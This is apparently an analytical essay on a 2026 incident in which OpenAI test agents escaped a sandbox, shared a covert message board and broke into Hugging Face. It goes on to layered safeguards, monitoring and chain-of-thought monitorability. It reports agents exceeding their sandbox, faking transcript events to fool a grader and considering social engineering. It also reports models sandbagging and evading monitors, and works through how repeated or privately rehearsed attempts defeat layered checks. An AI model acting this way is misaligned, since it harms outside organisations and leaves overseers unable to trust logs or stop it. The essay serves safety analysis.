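The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 started with very few channels. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to learn which safeguards the model needs. To measure the agents' full ability, it switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products and relied on a sandbox to contain the agents. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, because some tasks required installing them.

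The two detailed accounts are the technical report that OpenAI published in August and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research group that evaluates AI systems. For its investigation, two of its staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in the package service. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The package service also gave them access to the internet, through which they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that they ran code there on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, gained access to limited internal data and copied four private code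 repositories. They got from the first worker to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Persistence mattered because some of the tasks had no solution. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

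Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any task, and they could have submitted their answers and received full marks. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that a grader would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had not found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents looked for ways to fool the grader they imagined, and METR infers that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, this was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The classification is rough because METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts and lacked the time to check its labels closely.

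The agents' mistaken belief matters to sandbox designers because examining what the test rewarded would have revealed no reason for an agent to attack another company. In Leveson's terms, the agents had a false process model, which gave them a reason to use channels that they had no reason to use in the real test.

### The falsified transcripts

The agents, who believed a grader would read their transcripts, also tried to falsify them. METR found clear evidence of falsified steps in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In these steps, the transcript shows an agent running a command and receiving a result, when something else had happened. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials of the technique. Where agents explained their reasons, they said they wanted to fool the automated grader, and METR saw only rare, weak signs that they intended to deceive people.

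OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, which was based on transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two may differ partly over what counts as tampering with a log. METR found no case in which an agent changed an entry after it was recorded. Instead, the agents faked events, which the system then recorded accurately. The result is much the same for an overseer. The engineers' guarantees depend on accurate sensors, and here the machine had found a way to influence a sensor from inside the sandbox.

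### What OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed

The attack in July followed several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission and left one another messages | An OpenAI team, at about this time | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal research network | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
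| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service, after taking administrator control of it in June | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the agents out and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own infrastructure | A monitoring tool | OpenAI stopped the tests and, on 20 July, connected them with the attack |

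By 27 June the on-call staff knew that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. But OpenAI acknowledges that when it repaired the service in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered.

OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face as it happened. After reading about it, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, when responders investigating the separate alert of 19 July found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, and by 25 July it had stopped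 all training and use of the research model.

METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that they should continue anyway because the task was impossible and its peers were carrying out the attack.

### Poor construction or capable search?

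Engineers can fairly read the incident as a failure of ordinary security. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single login to the package service, and the service did not keep its users apart. OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet without permission about 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Within days of the break-in, OpenAI required a stronger type of sandbox, at first blocked all outgoing connections, and removed the package service from the environment. The speed of these changes suggests that much stricter isolation had been available all along, though it was less convenient. Kapoor and Narayanan base their judgement that known methods would have prevented the incident on facts like these. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, although it is easier to catch an attack that one has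 already studied.

Holders of premise 4 can point to what happened after the repair. The agents had taken control of the package service through a previously unknown flaw. Once responders discovered this, they roughly followed textbook advice by taking the service offline, withdrawing the shared login, blocking the flawed functions and reporting the flaw to the developer. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. Within 47 hours, agents had used it to reach the internet again, and they went on to exploit other flaws that had been unknown until then.

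The number of agents helps to explain why. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. One agent will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 20,000 succeeds is about 86% (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). If the agents share a message board, the others can then use the way out that one has found. OpenAI had designed its controls for separate agents, but hundreds of them worked together to search for a way out of the sandbox.

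The two readings explain different parts of the record. Poor construction and a bad decision on 27 June explain why this attack succeeded when it did, but not why a competent repair lasted less than two days. Testing similar models against the rebuilt sandbox would help show how much of the failure was due to the builders, but even if the sandbox held, the test would not show that it could contain stronger models.

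The incident also provides evidence both for and against premise 3. In the sample of 100 agents, METR found 66 with a general interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and some reasoned that broader capabilities would help the whole group. As the premise predicts, they sought resources for the sake of a narrow task. But several agents volunteered for experiments that they expected to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. They were willing to give up their own survival, at least once they believed they had little chance of passing.

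### A model that is less inclined to break out

After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of how often models try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found in preliminary results that these attempts can become more than 100 times rarer when the same kind of model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of a production system. The report attributes this result to the ChatGPT setup in one place and to the setup of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in another.

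A reduction of this size is valuable, but how much it helps depends on the number of agents. If 5% of agents would attempt a break-in under test conditions, a 100-fold drop would leave one in 2,000. A customer running a single agent would probably never see an attempt. Among 20,000 agents, about ten would still try, and one success could be enough if the agents can communicate.

In Bostrom's terms, the production setup is motivation selection rather than capability control, because it changes what the model tends to do and leaves its abilities intact. It also cannot replace the sandbox in capability tests. Developers measure a model's full ability by removing the instructions and filters that restrain its behaviour, so these tests need stronger isolation than the finished product does.

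### Other companies' agents

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations were misconfigured and that Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

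Because the setup was at fault, this is stronger evidence that it was poorly built than that a search can defeat a well-built one. It also shows how one channel can lead to others. Publishing a package takes a single connection, but other people's computers then fetch and run it. Limiting the number of connections the model could make would not have limited the number of machines that ran its code.

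Both companies reported on incidents that had already happened, which makes it hard to tell how common such behaviour is. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, all of them in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. These were cybersecurity tests, so the rate may be much lower in everyday use. In one case, an agent put pressure on a software maintainer, which shows that an agent can try to use a person to get round an obstacle without anyone having asked it to.

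The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a similar opportunity. One of them gained access to an email account and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It proposed this on the message board, where another agent vetoed it as social engineering, and according to METR the first agent accepted the veto. Since nothing in the sandbox blocked the email at that point, only the agents' own reluctance prevented it, and similar reluctance had not stopped them from breaking into the company's servers.

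### People as channels

How much a machine can do through a person depends partly on how persuasive it is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

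The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Then 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their slight improvement could have been chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

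The researchers next limited the length and speed of the AI's replies, much as a control engineer uses a valve to limit flow. Unrestricted replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while restricted ones were about 55 words long and took about 92 seconds, similar to the debaters' replies. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this advantage had come from the amount of information the AI supplied, since the restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

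This is the most direct evidence that restricting a text channel can reduce its effect, but also that such a restriction can be weak. Cutting the AI's words by four fifths reduced its effect on opinions by less than a third, from about 14 points to nearly 10. Another drawback was that participants felt they had learned less from the shorter messages.

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that people are already close to the limit of persuasion. The experiment supports them on skill, since an AI restricted to human speed and length did no better than a good debater. But a machine does not have to keep to those restrictions, and none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the unrestricted AI's average.

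People also cannot be relied on to filter out false claims. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. If company staff are no better at this than the participants were, a reviewer who approves an agent's work based on its own summary would be poorly placed to notice false claims in that summary.

They may well be better. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys and had little at stake, whereas a technician may know the system and risk losing his job. Changing someone's view of a policy is also very different from getting him to break a rule. The study's last experiment came somewhat closer to testing action by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

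Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is more reassuring for elections, where opinions have to last until polling day, than for safeguards, because a machine may need a person's agreement for only a minute to gain extra access. A waiting period before an approval takes effect, or a second approver who has never talked to the machine, would address that risk more directly than a limit on the length of its messages.

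### Hands and laboratories

Some effects need a physical step that text cannot perform. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI advice helps people with little laboratory experience. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to complete tasks that modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. A random half could use leading language models as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that normally restrict such questions.

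Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. On this evidence, novices' limited ability to carry out the AI's advice restricted its effect.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect of the AI. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues ran the trial between June and August 2025 with the models of that time, so it is weak evidence about what novices could do with the much more capable models of late 2026.

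Two separate limits held participants back, and one may outlast the other. The first was their lack of manual skill, which a better model cannot simply give them. The second was the quality of the advice. When participants asked for help with one of the harder tasks, the models often suggested the wrong materials, a limit that weakens as models improve. The manual limit also depends on who does the work. A trained biologist would have less difficulty carrying out the same advice, so how much protection the difficulty of laboratory work provides depends on whom the machine, or whoever is using it, can recruit.

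## Do layered safeguards hold when something searches for gaps?

Sandboxes leak and reviewers approve things they shouldn't, so engineers rarely rely on a single safeguard. They stack several so that one catches what another misses, a practice called defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025) describe it in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* using the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind cites it as a way to prevent misuse.

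Premise 4 (the search for gaps) requires the optimiser to find a plan that gets through a gap in every layer of safeguards. Whether the layers hold depends on how rare such plans are and how many plans the optimiser can try.

### Chance failures and sought-out failures

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much protection each one adds. The usual way to estimate the combined protection is to multiply the layers' failure rates. Suppose the online shop's coding agent faces four layers: limits on its access, an automatic filter, a second model that reviews its changes, and the engineer on call. If each stops 90% of harmful plans and they fail independently, the share that gets through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. An agent that produced one harmful plan a month would get one past all four layers about once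 in 800 years.

Reliability engineers assume that parts break and people slip at certain rates, while security engineers assume that somebody chooses when a failure happens. Schneier (2001), in the foreword to Anderson's *Security Engineering*, contrasts "Murphy's computer", which has to work despite random errors, with "Satan's computer", which has to work while an intelligent adversary tries to make it fail at the worst possible time. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) rejects the use of standard engineering risk assessment for terrorism because terrorists can research several kinds of attack before they pick one.

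A coding agent that keeps rewording a rejected change until it goes through is searching for gaps too, without any malice. If it tries *N* independent plans and each has probability *p* of passing every layer, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *N* at 10,000, this probability is about 63%. The once-in-800-years event is now more likely than not, even though the layers are as good as before.

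A fifth layer that also stops 90% would cut the figure to about 10%, and the optimiser would need 100,000 plans to get back to 63%. The extra layer is good value for the defenders if it costs less than a search ten times as long, but poor value if it is another human reviewer and the search costs a few dollars of computing.

### Failed attempts that people can see

The 63% assumes that nobody notices the failures. Burglars rarely get to try 10,000 windows, because somebody calls the police. Suppose that overseers catch each failed attempt with probability *d* and then halt the system for good. Each attempt has three possible results: it succeeds, with probability *p*; it fails and the overseers catch it, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*; or it fails unnoticed and the system tries again. The chance of success before capture is the first probability divided by the sum of the first two:

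p/(p + d − pd).

With *d* at 0.5, the optimiser gets only about two attempts on average, so its chance of success is about 0.02%. Even with *d* at 0.01, the chance is about 1%. A mediocre alarm that reliably leads to a halt can therefore be more useful than an extra layer.

Real systems break the assumptions behind these figures, mostly to the optimiser's advantage. One assumption is that the optimiser learns nothing from a failed attempt. A combination lock with four dials has 10,000 settings, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 turns. Similarly, an optimiser that learns which layer stopped it can keep whatever got it through the earlier layers and change only the rest. It would then need about 37 attempts on average instead of 10,000.

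The formula also counts only attempts against the real safeguards. A system that understands them well can test plans in private, where failures set off no alarm, and then try only the most promising ones. If many copies are running, halting one leaves the others free to continue.

| Situation | Success before capture, *d* = 0.5 | Success before capture, *d* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind attempts against four independent layers | 0.02% | 1% |
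| The system learns which layer stopped it | 0.1% | 71% |
| It rehearses in private until one real attempt in ten would work | 18% | 92% |
| 10,000 copies try separately, and overseers halt only the copy they catch | 86% | Almost 100% |

Plans are rarely independent of one another, which helps the defenders. If 10,000 plans are variations on 100 basic ideas, they may succeed or fail in groups of 100. The search then amounts to 100 tries, and its chance of success is about 1% even if nobody is watching.

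The value of *d* also depends on people acting on what they see. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to their own agents and let the run continue, so the effective *d* for that attempt was zero. Overseers also may not be able to rely on noticing such attempts, because a capable system may learn what its monitors look for.

### Do the layers fail independently?

The other large assumption is that a plan which beats one layer is no more likely to beat the next. Cuoq (2012) argues in *Security and safety* that this is never safe to assume against an attacker, because the layers all tend to fail in the same circumstances, "namely when a smart attacker is trying to get through them". His example is the immigration form that asks visitors whether they plan to overthrow the government. A terrorist clever enough to smuggle explosives past the scanners will also know what to write on the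 form. In the extreme case, each layer stops 90% of attackers because 90% of attackers are clumsy, and the other 10% get past all four layers.

Layers can fail together even when nobody is attacking them. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, which meant having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the outputs. The promised reliability depended on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption and provides the best-known evidence that layers can fail together.

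Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it among themselves. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

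Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), but this happened 1,255 times. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults affected more than one program. For instance, more than one student overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. The students had made the same mistakes in the same difficult places, where an optimiser would also do best to look.

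Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. From the start, they had acknowledged that the experiment covered one small problem, and had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Five agent systems, running models from several developers, wrote the 48 accepted programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, against 115 expected. Many calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Programs from different agents, in different languages, often failed on exactly the same cases.

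Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues let the programs vote in groups of three, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of all individual failures came from one bad program, which two better partners could outvote. The worst group of three still failed 419 times, since a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters share. This problem may grow if the layers are AI models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

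Even a small overlap in the layers' flaws can remove most of the benefit of adding layers. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on layered guardrails for generative AI, shows that stacking cannot lower the guaranteed failure rate below the share of cases in which a common cause defeats every layer. Suppose 1% of harmful plans exploit a flaw shared by all four of the shop's layers. Then at least 1% get through, a hundred times the earlier figure, and adding layers with the same flaw would not help. A search of 100 plans now does about as well as a search of 10,000 did before. If failed attempts are visible, the optimiser's chance of success rises from 0.02% to 2% when *d* is 0.5, and from 1% to 50% when *d* is 0.01.

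Engineers cannot rely on testing to find such overlaps when the permitted failure rate is very low. Showing that joint failures happen less than once in a billion cases would take about three billion trials with no joint failure. In their NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in software that has to be this reliable.

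### Alignment techniques as layers

Dung and Mai ask the same question about methods for training AI systems to behave well. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, they would all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten cases if their failures were perfectly correlated. To see which is closer to the truth, they judged whether each of seven techniques could fail under each of seven conditions, such as a model learning to deceive early in its training.

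The three easiest techniques to use are very similar. Developers can train a model on human judgements of its answers, on another AI's judgements, or on the judgements of a supervisor weaker than the model. All three may fail under the same five conditions, which include early deception, later training on a narrow task that makes a model misbehave much more widely, and tasks where judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it. Using all three would therefore add much less protection than three independent safeguards would.

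Dung and Mai found that debate and representation engineering make a more promising pair. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Under six of the seven conditions, at least one of the two should work. Both could still fail if the model generalises from its training in a dangerous way, and nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

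Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They use argument to identify conditions under which techniques might fail, and do not measure how often the techniques fail together. They also leave out monitoring and other controls that work even when training has gone wrong. A deceptive model might defeat several training methods at once, but its deception would not raise a spending limit. The analysis is therefore a stronger warning to a developer who stacks training methods than to an engineer who combines one of them with a sandbox and a spending limit.

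### Diverse layers, early halts and simple parts

Engineers can work towards independence. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for causes that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them. The paper mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. A fourth identical part would probably have vibrated too. In the shop, the same kind of analysis might show that the filter and the reviewing model come from one supplier, or that one stolen password opens both.

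Engineers can also use diversity to trigger a halt instead of a vote. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew used backup procedures to fly on and land. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red whenever two programs disagreed. This approach works without knowing which program is right, and even when most of the programs are wrong, as long as one gives a different output. A harmful plan therefore gets through only if it causes the same error in every program. In the formula, halting at the first anomaly raises *d*.

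The method needs a safe state to fall back on. A train has one when it stops at a red signal, but a shop whose agent stops halfway through a database change may not. The method also costs money, because false alarms interrupt legitimate work. If the shop's agent takes 10,000 legitimate actions a day and the checks wrongly object to one in 1,000, the agent will stop ten times a day, and managers will soon want less sensitive checks.

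The engineers' last answer, as in Sha's Simplex architecture, is to make the most important layer simple enough to verify. *SAGE* describes a design in which a filter or monitor has no route to the functions that release dangerous output, so an attacker who takes over the filter still cannot release anything. If the proof is right and the real system matches it, no plan gets through this part however long the optimiser searches, whereas a longer search could find a way past a layer that stops 90% of plans. The optimiser would have to look for gaps elsewhere, for example among the people who hold the keys.

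### Can anyone check an arbitrary program?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that even perfect engineers could not build a checker that always recognises harmful programs. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable: no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If an instruction that harms people is added to the end of a program, the combined program does harm only if the original one stops. Such a checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can guarantee its containment.

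In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied that engineers don't need to check arbitrary programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, they note, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Engineers can likewise choose designs that they know how to check. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply and objected that restricted programs could not deal with problems such as epidemics or poverty. CSER answers that those problems aren't arbitrary either, and that designers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. Yudkowsky, who is not optimistic about control, similarly argued in a passage quoted by Yampolskiy that a claim that safe AI is impossible covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it.

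A gatekeeper can also reject every program it cannot prove safe, which keeps out all the harmful programs and some harmless ones. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it excludes only a checker that judges every program correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checkers might work with a very small error rate, but under premise 4 an optimiser would search for exactly the programs that such a checker gets wrong. If a gatekeeper errs only by rejecting harmless programs, the optimiser has no wrongly accepted program to find.

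Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI systems entirely from operations with proven properties, so that safety comes from the architecture and the system always stops. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), acknowledges that a guarantee of stopping makes alignment possible to check but doesn't make a system aligned. It planned to apply the method to large language models but had not yet done so. CSER also concedes that programs can be too complex to predict in practice, even when no theorem rules out predicting them. This complexity is the main difficulty with today's models.

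## Does monitoring work when the system can model its monitors?

Operators can watch a complex program run and step in even when nobody can predict what it will do. This protects them only if an alarm leads to a halt and still works when the program can model what triggers the alarm.

### What a monitor has to deliver

A monitor prevents harm only if some reading changes when the system enters a dangerous state, and a person or a mechanism such as a circuit breaker receives that reading in time and acts on it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes much the same sequence for AI, in which the monitor detects concerning behaviour and triggers an automated safeguard or a human review.

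What counts as dangerous can change during a task. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, argues that OpenAI judged its agents' intentions only once, at the start of the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks operators should reassess a task whenever the system acquires new abilities (Ramesh, *When the sandbox won't hold*, 2026).

### Two states with the same reading

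Control theorists call a system observable if a record of its outputs and the commands it received is enough to work out its internal state. Suppose two robots are on identical 10-metre tracks with a wall at the end, and each has only a speedometer. One is at 2 metres and the other at 9, and both are moving towards the wall at 1 metre per second. While they receive the same commands, their readings will be identical until the second robot hits the wall one second later. A longer record or a cleverer analyst would not have helped, because the readings contain no information about position.

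A position sensor would have been enough on its own, since two position readings half a second apart also give the speed. For linear systems there is a general test. Write the system as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, with readings y = Cx,

where *x* lists the *n* state variables and *u* is the command. The system is observable exactly when the rows of C, CA, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ include *n* independent ones. The robot has two state variables, position and speed. The speedometer gives the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), which contain only one independent row, while the position sensor gives (1, 0) and (0, 1).

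Premise 5 (misleading tests) describes an unobservable state in this sense, so more of the same readings cannot expose a deceptive agent, although a different kind of sensor might. Unlike the agent, the robot has no control over what its speedometer shows, because C is fixed in the equation.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Monitoring can fail badly even when the system has no such influence. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, describes how an American stockbroker lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

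Knight had installed new software on the router that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders switched it on. The function had once counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders when a customer's request was complete, but a change in 2005 had disabled the count, and Knight had not retested the function.

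Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market, which led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

Senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the monitoring tool did not display limits, raise alarms or block orders, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and they then began to fail in the same way.

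Knight therefore had readings that tracked the dangerous state, but no way to get them to someone who would understand them and no rule for what to do next. The SEC points out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. Since 212 orders went in and millions came out, even a crude comparison would have revealed the fault.

On average, each minute of delay cost Knight about $10 million. AI companies' monitors also run with a delay. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, who found that OpenAI reviewed almost all of its internal coding agents' sessions, but with a delay of about 30 minutes. By then, a colleague might already have merged the agent's code. The researchers also warn that staff tend to trim monitoring rules that have never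 caught anything, and that a monitor keeps checking a new model against the old model's behaviour until someone updates the monitor.

OpenAI tightened its rules after the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour would have been quick enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, but too slow to limit Knight's losses, which were complete in 45 minutes.

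### Reading a model's written reasoning

Knight's router was not optimising for anything the emails could affect, whereas an optimiser may score better if its monitor raises no alarm. The monitor's reading is then a proxy for safe behaviour, and premise 2 (imperfect measures) applies to it.

The most closely studied case is the chain of thought, the text that many language models write while working on a problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls monitoring this text a new and fragile opportunity for safety. The paper, written by researchers from competing AI companies as well as research institutes, gives two reasons why the text might reveal a plan to misbehave.

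Models write out their reasoning partly because they have to. In a transformer, the usual design, information passes through a fixed stack of layers in one direction each time the model produces a piece of text. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes something down and reads it back, so any sufficiently long series of steps has to pass through the text. Models also often write out their reasoning when they could manage without it. Some that cheated in tests, for example, have written phrases such as "Let's hack".

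Neither reason guarantees that a monitor can find the plan. A model could write down harmless steps and work out the incriminating ones internally, and some harmful actions need little reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The omissions don't prove concealment, since later work cited by Exame found that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them.

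Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the model's reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by writing about it less. The monitor finds fewer plans to cheat in both cases. For this reason, OpenAI says it hides the reasoning from the automated graders that score a model's work during training.

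Graders saw the reasoning in some training runs for recent OpenAI models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI offered evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. But hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't remove all the training pressure on it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parts of a network may produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answer to look good can also change the reasoning.

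### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI published a study called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. About six months later, that reassurance no longer held. When the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to alter its written reasoning in 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did so in 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

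OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Most of this evidence comes from such adversarial tests, in which OpenAI gave the model the motive and the instruction. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and suggests the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

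OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This suggests better behaviour if the monitor catches the same share of each model's violations. Suppose Sol commits 100 violations and the monitor flags 80 of them. If Astra gets 40 flags, it could have committed 50 violations at the same 80% detection rate, or 100 at a 40% rate. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, but the number of flags cannot establish this once monitorability has fallen.

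Financial Express reports that in tests by AISI, Astra completed a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, though this fell substantially when the researchers stated the task's limits more explicitly. Astra often acknowledged those limits in its reasoning before crossing them, so a monitor that read the reasoning would often have had evidence to find.

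### Results since October 2026

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, concludes that models will keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. It measured how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better text prediction and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. The study calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

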